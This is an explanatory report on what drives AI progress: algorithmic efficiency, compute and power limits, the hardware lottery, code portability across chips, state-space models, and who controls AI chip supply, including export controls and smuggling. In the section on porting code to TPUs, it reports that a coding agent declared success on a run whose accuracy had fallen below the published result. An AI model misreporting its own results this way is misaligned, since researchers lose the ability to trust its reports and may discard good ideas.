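In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements on small models to try to find the sources of that gain. Most made training less than twice as efficient, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but combining all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement.

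The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to a large 2023 training run gives a factor of 352 for the switch to an early form of transformer. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

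In a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together might make training only about 20 times more efficient. Most of the larger gain was available only to companies that could also afford much more computing. The figures are uncertain because the researchers tested models with fewer than 30 million weights and extrapolated to far larger ones. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

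The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Some gains are missed by estimates of both hardware and algorithmic progress. FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so it doesn't show up in algorithmic estimates based on FLOP or in hardware estimates based on chip specifications. Nor does DeepSeek-V3's rule for sending each token to at most four servers. Much of the benefit of fitting models and software to chips appears only as higher utilisation, which Epoch AI left out of its breakdown because it had data for just 22 models. Among those models, utilisation rose by a factor of about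 1.1 a year.

Better training data also makes hardware's contribution harder to estimate. In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment by Patel and Han that compared progress in data with progress in model design between 2019 and 2025. They say one naive reading of the result is that most progress up to 2024 came from data. Epoch AI likewise suggests that data quality and a few changes that work best at scale may explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, but adds that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

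### Limits on chips and training time

The computing power used for training is growing faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging limited chip production in 2025.

Since 2020, training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, so fivefold annual growth in training compute requires about 3.6 times as much chip capacity each year. If the world's chip capacity grows only 2.5 times a year, the share used by the largest run will double about every two years, which cannot continue indefinitely.

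Individual sites are growing more slowly still. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies that the largest site's capacity will grow about 2.2 times a year. A company that wants to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year would probably have to combine several sites.

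Longer training runs will not help for much longer either. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length for a training run is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around May 2027, although the uncertainty range extends to September 2029. After that, companies would need to add chips faster to keep computing power growing at the same rate.

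### Limits on electricity and money

Chips are becoming more efficient, but their total power use is still rising. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's newer overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. It also reports that the B200 (2024) does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 (2020), an improvement of about 32% a year. Recent progress may therefore be closer to 30% a year than 40%.

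If the computing power of new chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and their energy efficiency by a factor of 1.4, the electricity needed to run each year's new chips grows by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI found a similar trend in the leading AI supercomputers, whose power needs doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. By late 2025, AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

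Performance per watt and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar of AI chips still draws roughly the same power. Electricity demand therefore grows with spending on chips. If a company could not get any more electricity, it could still replace old chips with new ones, but its computing power would eventually grow only as fast as energy efficiency, by 30% to 40% a year.

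Money is the third limit. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will be followed in four years by one that costs $150 billion. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026, growing about 1.6 times a year. Training costs cannot outpace total spending forever. Companies also have limited room to shift money from other activities, because chips and computing time already make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies with published breakdowns.

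### What happens if spending levels off

With a fixed budget, a company's training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar:

| Scenario | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 5 times | 2.9 years |
| Fixed budget, chip trend since 2023 | 1.49 times | 11.5 years |
| Fixed budget, longer-run chip trend | 1.32 times | 16.6 years |

The increase that now takes one year would take four to six years. Growth in the world's total computing capacity would slow more gradually, since companies would still add new chips to the ones they had. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing 2.5 times a year when spending stops rising, and no chips are retired. Total capacity would grow 1.9 times in the next year and 1.7 times in the year after, and its annual growth would eventually approach 1.5 times.

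Algorithms could continue to improve, but researchers need computing to test them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing power available for experiments. The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A's percentage growth rate is λ/β times that of E, so slower growth in computing power eventually slows improvements in algorithms too.

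The researchers applied the model to AI time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do software tasks that the system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled every seven months, and OpenAI's research computing grew at nearly the same rate. If only chips improved from then on, the researchers' model predicts that time horizons would double every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

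Whitfill and colleagues also tried a milder slowdown, based on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025. In that case, the time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI must complete tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

Models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families were compared as a check. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. Results from two families are limited evidence for such a long-range forecast.

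Recent progress also suggests that training compute and AI progress are less closely linked than the model assumes. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI still describes training compute as growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020. A change in method therefore seems to have sped up progress without faster growth in training compute. But reasoning models produce more tokens per answer, so they need more compute for inference.

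Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing limits research more than labour does. If AI systems took over the research and could find better algorithms with few experiments, progress might continue quickly on a fixed stock of chips. The evidence from LSTMs and transformers gives reason to doubt this, because the most valuable improvement looked much less impressive in small experiments than at scale.

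## How available hardware steers which ideas are pursued

The supply of chips limits how much research anyone can do, and their design favours some ideas over others. A network built from large matrix multiplications can use most of an accelerator's circuits, while one built from other operations leaves many of them idle. Hooker (2020) calls this a hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

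### Hooker's argument

For decades, Moore's law made general-purpose processors faster so reliably that chip companies had little reason to risk anything else. Researchers could not influence chip design, so they treated the hardware as fixed. But an idea needs a sound algorithm, suitable hardware and suitable software all at once, and if any of them is missing, a good idea can look like a failure. Hooker gives three main examples:

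- **Babbage's analytical engine.** In 1837 Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer that could in principle run any program. He never built it, partly because he could not make precise enough parts. Engineers had to rediscover ideas such as conditional branching a century later.
- **Neural networks before GPUs.** By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and the method for training them, but CPUs were too slow at matrix multiplication to train networks with many layers. Specialised chips of the period found too few buyers. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.
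- **Capsule networks.** This design for image recognition groups neurons into capsules, which send their outputs to the later capsules that agree with them. It aims to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

Software can also steer which ideas researchers pursue. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems of logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

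Hooker thinks specialised chips worsen the problem of available hardware steering which ideas are pursued. A new chip pays off only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so companies design chips for models that already have customers.

Neural networks are the strongest of these cases, because much the same algorithms failed on one kind of hardware and succeeded on another. But larger training datasets arrived in the same years, so hardware may not explain all of the difference. Babbage's engine is a weaker case because it had to wait for better technology but did not lose to a worse idea that suited the technology of the day. Capsule networks run slowly on current chips, but that does not show they would outperform other methods on different ones. Hooker concedes that there is little data on how an idea would have done with different hardware.

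The argument therefore needs evidence for two claims. The first is that switching away from the usual combination of hardware and software is difficult, which researchers can measure by moving programs between chips. The second is that this difficulty has kept better ideas from succeeding, which is much harder to establish.

### Moving functions from GPUs to TPUs

In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured how hard it is to move AI software between types of hardware. From each of three popular AI frameworks, they took the 20 most used functions and a random sample from every level of popularity, for a total of 63 to 65 functions per framework. They then ran the frameworks' own tests of these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

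| Framework | Failed fully or partly on the GPU | Failed fully or partly on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, of those that ran on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Popular functions did no better, with 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used failing on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The function that slowed the most, which sorts a list, went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds.

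These slowdowns are larger than a researcher would see in a long training run, because the tests were so small that fixed overhead, such as compiling a function or moving data to the chip, could take up most of the time. The failures are more informative. JAX, which Google designed to work with the TPU's compiler, ran almost everything on the same chip where PyTorch failed nearly half the time, so most of PyTorch's failures came from its software rather than the chip.

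### Newer tests of portability

In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested PyTorch on five companies' chips. They split about 4,000 real models into parts and recombined them into 100,000 new ones.

| Chip | Operators with hardware support | Models whose output differs from Nvidia's | Models that fail to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 488 | – | under 0.1% |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
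| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 332 | 14.1% | 2.2% |

Huawei's and Apple's chips lack some operators, including some for sparse matrices and fast attention. Random combinations of model parts probably need these missing operators more often than ordinary models do, but a researcher with an unusual idea may need them too.

By 2026, coding agents could do much of the work of moving a program from one kind of chip to another. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code move ten PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia L4 GPU to a TPU. Eight either preserved the original paper's main result or, if the original code also failed to reproduce that result on the GPU, matched the GPU run. Three of the eight also trained faster and more cheaply than on the GPU. The agent's work cost a median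 of $9.74 per project and took about two hours, although people had to step in 2.4 times on average. The researchers had picked small projects that looked feasible, so harder ones could go worse.

Of the agent's 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. A failure without an error message can make a good idea look bad. One project used LoRA+, a method for adapting a trained model, whose inventors reported 86.5% accuracy against 85.6% for the older method, LoRA. LoRA+ again scored 86.5% on the GPU and on one TPU chip. In a separate test on four TPU chips, it scored 84.9%, and the agent reported success. The likely cause of the lower score was a software library that limited the size of each chip's gradient before averaging the gradients, whereas the GPU version limited the gradient of the whole batch once. A researcher who had only the four-chip result and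 the published figure for LoRA would have concluded that LoRA+ was worse than LoRA.

Better software can remove some of these barriers without a new chip. In April 2026, Basile, Ko and colleagues announced TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch directly on TPUs, the combination that had done worst in 2023. Sun and colleagues used it to train a version of GPT-2 in 1.98 hours, compared with 2.44 hours using the older software on the same TPU and 3.68 hours on the GPU. The TPU was busy 88% of the time, up from 11% with the older software. TorchTPU came with a newer version of PyTorch, which may account for part of the gain.

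AI agents still have trouble writing kernels for less common chips. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests AI-written kernels on several companies' hardware, found that missing functions, language features or number formats affected at least 10 of 110 operators on chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX.

As a remedy, Hooker proposed making it easier to try new combinations of hardware, software and algorithms, and AI agents now make this easier for small projects. But agents cannot add circuits to a chip, so any operation that the chip's existing circuits don't suit will stay slow.

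### The risk of a monoculture

In a 2025 post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind argue that researchers recast their problems as chains of matrix multiplications to benefit from decades of work on chips and compilers. Chip companies then add more matrix circuits to serve those researchers, which puts other ideas at a greater disadvantage. Even a once-standard choice can become disadvantaged. Nvidia's Rubin handles 8-bit integers, which the first TPU used, far more slowly than 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8).

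Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg say matrix chips made the deep learning revolution possible. They worry that nobody has shown that every part of intelligence reduces well to matrix multiplication. If the approach reached a limit, the alternatives would lack chips, compilers, trained people and funding.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg would rather make accelerators more general and easier to program than fund many kinds of hardware or make the current kind cheaper and easier to get. Their precedent is the GPU, which Nvidia opened to scientific computing before anyone knew how useful it would be for AI. In 2012 that flexibility let researchers use two GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. They also want AI tools to search for new algorithms and chip designs together. One candidate is the fast feedforward network, which replaces a large matrix multiplication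 with a series of yes-or-no decisions, so that each input uses only a few neurons.

Making AI chips more general would cost companies money. If new general-purpose circuits displaced 10% of a chip's matrix units, companies would need about 11% more chips to do the same matrix work. A company that paid for these chips would share the benefit of any resulting breakthrough with its competitors, so it has little reason to pay for much more flexibility than its own customers need. OpenAI made its Jalapeño chip flexible, but mainly to handle changes in the language models it already runs.

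### Why good ideas might win anyway

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument on the other side. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first but not in the long run. As computing became cheaper, general methods based on search and learning overtook these programs. On this view, neural networks won because they keep improving with more computing power.

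A shared platform also lets improvements build on each other. FlashAttention sped up attention, a step that nearly all language models use, and a faster matrix unit helps every network that relies on matrix multiplication. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg acknowledge this and add that ideas compete on more equal terms when everyone uses the same hardware.

Matrix multiplication also has a physical advantage. It reuses each number many times, so it needs fewer fetches from memory, which are slow and use a lot of energy. An algorithm that uses each number only once would therefore be inefficient on almost any conventional chip, even one that wasn't designed for matrix multiplication.

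The order of events also fits the view that companies built matrix hardware because neural networks already worked. AlexNet succeeded three years before Google began using its TPU and five years before Nvidia added tensor cores.

Sutton compares general methods with ones that rely on human knowledge, so his argument does not predict which of two general methods will win if the available chips suit only one. His own chess example shows that the type of computing can matter, since the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used special hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the hardware lottery affected which designs became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, but does not prove that the alternatives to transformers were better.

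### State-space models as a test case

If good ideas can be recast to fit the hardware, the lottery does less harm. State-space models, a family of alternatives to attention, are a good test. They summarise everything read so far in a state of fixed size, so they have no KV cache that grows with the text. In simplified form, the state h and output y at each token are

h(t) = a(t) × h(t − 1) + b(t) × x(t)

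y(t) = c(t) × h(t)

where x is the input and a sets how much of the old state remains. In Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, these factors depend on the current token, so the model can choose what to remember.

Mamba calculated its states with a scan, a parallel method for running totals. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, explains that a scan cannot use the matrix units that provide most of an accelerator's speed. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, solved this by rewriting the calculation as a matrix multiplication. Suppose a is always 0.5, b and c are 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 6. One step at a time, the outputs are 4, then 0.5×4 + 2 = 4, then 0.5×4 + 6 = 8. A matrix gives all three at once:

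| | Weight on 4 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second output | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Third output | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |

The matrix grows with the square of the text's length, so the new version, Mamba-2, uses it only within short chunks and passes the state from one chunk to the next.

The new method ran 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's scan. It matched FlashAttention-2's speed at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. To make it work, Dao and Gu had to simplify the model, which they describe as a slight loss of expressive power. In Mamba, different numbers in the state can fade at different rates, while in Mamba-2 large groups of them share one rate at each step.

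*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, says that Mamba-2 performs worse than the original Mamba when both use the same resources at inference. The hardware had steered the designers towards a model that trained faster but performed worse in use.

Models of this family had also lost the ability to tell reliably whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A single-layer LSTM, a much older design, can do this, but Mamba-2 cannot. Its factor a is always positive, so it can shrink the state but never flip its sign. Mamba-3 lets the state rotate, so one 1 can turn it halfway round and a second 1 returns it to the start. Lahoti and colleagues found a way to add this rotation with little extra computation, and Mamba-3 solved such tasks almost perfectly.

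Mamba-3 changes the Mamba model to make better use of the chip when generating text. During generation, Mamba performs about 2.5 operations per byte of data moved, while an H100 needs about 295 to stay busy. Batching does not help, because each user has a separate state. One version of Mamba-3 therefore updates the state with a small matrix multiplication, which does up to four times as much arithmetic as Mamba-2 in about the same time. With 1.5 billion weights, this version scored an average of 2.2 points higher than a transformer on standard language tests and 1.9 points higher than Mamba-2. However, the change can make training take up to twice as long, and the advantage might not hold in frontier models, which are far larger.

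Transformers are still the standard, but state-space models and related designs have entered the mainstream as parts of hybrids. A hybrid keeps some attention layers, which can look up earlier tokens exactly, and uses layers with a fixed-size state for the rest. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from Nvidia, Tencent and the Kimi team that match the performance of pure transformers and are much more efficient.

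State-space models therefore survived a poor fit with the hardware, but the rewrite took unusual expertise. Tri Dao, who worked on both Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, had also led the work on FlashAttention. Without such a specialist, an idea might have stayed slow and attracted little interest. We can't tell from successes like Mamba how many ideas were lost that way.

### Separating merit from fit

Researchers usually compare methods by GPU time or by the number of operations, and both measures can mislead. Suppose methods A and B reach the same accuracy, but A needs 100 units of arithmetic and B needs only 50. A GPU runs A at 50% of its peak speed and B at 5%. Suppose engineers then design a chip for B with the same number of transistors as the GPU. The table gives two possible results for that chip.

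| Comparison | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic needed | 100 | 50 | B |
| Time on the GPU | 200 | 1,000 | A |
| Time on its own chip, if B runs at 40% of the GPU's peak | 200 | 125 | B |
| Time on its own chip, if B runs at 20% of the GPU's peak | 200 | 250 | A |

If the chip reached 40%, B would be the better idea and would have lost only because of the GPU. If it reached 20%, perhaps because B has to move too much data, A would be the better idea. Comparing energy use is also fair, provided each method runs on hardware that suits it. Building a leading-edge chip for each promising idea would cost hundreds of millions of dollars per chip, so researchers would have to rely on simulators, FPGAs or energy models.

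Two studies from earlier sections come close to comparing ideas without the mainstream one's advantage on GPUs, and both favour the mainstream idea. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs needed far more computation than transformers to reach the same results, so keeping GPUs busier was not the only reason transformers won. Yan and colleagues found that, on similar chips, spiking networks used less energy than ordinary ones only when spikes were rare.

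The comparisons in the Mamba papers use GPU speed, model size and accuracy, so they do not show how the original Mamba, a state-space model, would perform against a transformer on a chip designed for scans.

Comparing methods at equal energy or equal transistor count would still leave transformers with an advantage, because thousands of researchers have spent years tuning them, while the best settings for a neglected method may be unknown. A fair test would also have to give both methods the same tuning budget and compare them at several model sizes, since the gap between LSTMs and transformers was much smaller in small models than in large ones.

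## Who controls AI hardware

Researchers need thousands of chips to test an idea at full scale, and only a few companies design, make or own that many. Co-design adds to this concentration because it favours companies large enough to develop a model and a chip together. Money, factory capacity and government policy also affect who controls the hardware.

### The supply chain and its narrow points

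Epoch AI describes a supply chain that is narrow at almost every stage:

| Stage | Companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, in the Netherlands | The only maker |
| Fabrication of processors | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Nearly all AI chips, except most of Huawei's newest |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Most of the world's supply |
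| Packaging, which joins a processor to its HBM | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | The large majority of AI computing capacity |

The scarcest stage changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD took nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then expanded, and HBM ran short instead. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies took nearly all of the world's HBM but used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers. Phones and PCs use those wafers too, so an AI company that wanted more could outbid a phone maker.

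All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the ASML machines to equip them. A start-up with a better chip design would have to compete with those offers to get memory.

A country does not necessarily control the companies or factories on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes where companies are headquartered from where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while Vietnamese companies hold one position. The United States can restrict what TSMC and ASML sell, even though neither company is American, because both rely on American technology.

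### Who designs, owns and hosts the chips

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

| Share of the world's AI computing capacity | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by Nvidia | Over 66% | Late 2025 |
| Owned by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 71% | End of 2025 |
| Owned by Google alone | About 25% | End of 2025 |
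| Owned by Chinese companies | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Located in the United States | 72% | Chips added since 2022 |
| Located in China | About 10% | Chips added since 2022 |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the five American companies' share at 63% in early 2024. The national figures come from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, rely on customs records, and include chips that China makes itself. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips and covers a different period from the 10% figure, so the two do not contradict each other.

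China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of its computing power. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports from the same data that China has about 18% of the chips, but that many are weaker models. The US share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

These are estimates, since chip companies rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that the upper end of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. Peak speed also doesn't account for memory and software, so two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents may get different amounts of work done.

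OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power instead of owning the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, so it depends on Google for chips while competing with Google's models.

### How co-design favours large companies

Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes ten thousand or a million. *Design Conductor* put the cost of designing a leading-edge chip at well over $400 million. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and supplies the finished chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Spread over that quarter's shipments, $400 million comes to $500 per chip. A laboratory that needed only 10,000 chips would pay $40,000 per chip for the design alone, roughly Epoch AI's figure for the full price of an Nvidia B300.

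Software also ties buyers to the market leader. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, in 2007, and researchers have built up kernels and libraries for it since then. Suppose a rival chip is 20% cheaper, but moving to it takes $3 million of engineers' time. A company that spends $10 million on chips would save only $2 million, less than the cost of moving, while one that spends $1 billion would save $200 million. CUDA therefore ties small buyers to Nvidia more strongly than the largest ones. Coding agents are making the move cheaper, as Sun and colleagues found with small research projects, but a company would still need people who can check the result.

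A laboratory that helps design a chip also gets a head start. Google DeepMind worked with the designers of the TPU 8t and 8i before any outside customer could use the chips, so it could plan its models around their strengths. Google had used its first TPU for three years before it began renting out later versions in 2018. OpenAI now has a similar advantage with its Jalapeño chip.

### Money, factories and electricity

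Designing a chip costs far less than using it at scale. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion will fund a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic. That is almost 90 times the $400 million design cost, and 20 gigawatts at the same rate would cost $700 billion.

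Anthropic's position suggests that money and supply matter more than owning a chip design. Anthropic trains frontier models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. It also influences hardware by advising Amazon on future versions of Trainium, which it could not do as a small customer.

China has far less computing capacity than the United States, mainly because it cannot make or buy enough advanced chips. Electricity limits how quickly companies can build, but it does not explain this gap, because China has plenty of power. Co-design probably affects which of the richest companies gets the cheapest computing more than it affects which companies can compete at all.

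### More suppliers, but the same factory

Other chip designers are challenging Nvidia's lead. TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025, and about a third of what Nvidia ships in an average quarter, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

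Many of these chips are going to outside laboratories. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom is also increasing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. A laboratory that can run its models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs can bargain with all three suppliers.

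Competition between chip designers gives the largest buyers more choice but doesn't broaden the supply chain much. Broadcom works on chips for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. More competition could even make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) scarcer.

Efficient open-weight models also spread access, because anyone can download one and run it on whatever hardware is available without asking its developer. DeepSeek's compact caches and the small models that run on laptops reduce the number of chips a user needs. This makes AI easier to use but doesn't make it easier to train. The developers of the largest open models still need big clusters, and they can stop releasing weights at any time.

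### Two deals over SRAM chips

Groq and Cerebras both build chips that keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM, so neither company depends on HBM, the scarcest component. Their recent deals have opposite effects on who controls AI hardware.

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired much of its staff, for a reported $20 billion. The hires included Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU. Groq continued as a separate company and kept the right to license its technology to others, but it lost most of the people who could develop it further. The deal strengthened Nvidia by turning a rival design into one of its own products. The design may also reach far more customers than it could have through Groq alone.

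In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028, for more than $10 billion. The deal reduces OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia and gives Cerebras, an independent chip designer, money for its next chips. But it also reserves much of Cerebras's output for one of the world's largest buyers, and Cerebras still relies on TSMC to make its wafers.

### US export controls

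The United States has changed its rules on selling AI chips to China repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits, which stops sales of the H800 that DeepSeek used for V3. |
| December 2024 | It restricts sales of HBM. |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. |
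| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but China then limits imports of the chip. |
| December 2025 | It announces a plan to allow sales of the more powerful H200. |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips had stalled by spring 2026 while China's government promoted domestic chips. Chinese policy therefore limits the supply of Nvidia chips too.

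TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in another country. The latest rule deals with this gap. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), it treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, and companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now need a licence, because US officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

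China rents a large part of its AI computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity that Chinese companies can use remotely in 2026 at the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips. A forecast made before the new rule put it at 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

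Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them:

- **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** Indictments and news reports describe almost 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them in two cases. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, Epoch AI got a central estimate of 530,000.
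- **Chips on sale in China.** Multiplying the number of dealers by their likely sales, and allowing for chips that bypass dealers, gave 700,000.

The range is wide mainly because so little is known about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling may have been detected.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Servers and cooling roughly double a chip's own power use. If the figure includes them, it would mean about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 1.9 million if all were B200s. The figure also covers most of 2026, so it may be compatible with Epoch AI's estimate.

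Trade statistics support the claim that smuggling is substantial, though much of the discrepancy between countries' records can be innocent. Nanos and colleagues note that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan only in China's figures. Many servers also contain no AI chips. Prices are more suggestive of smuggling, since servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

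### Huawei's chips and the Horinger data centre

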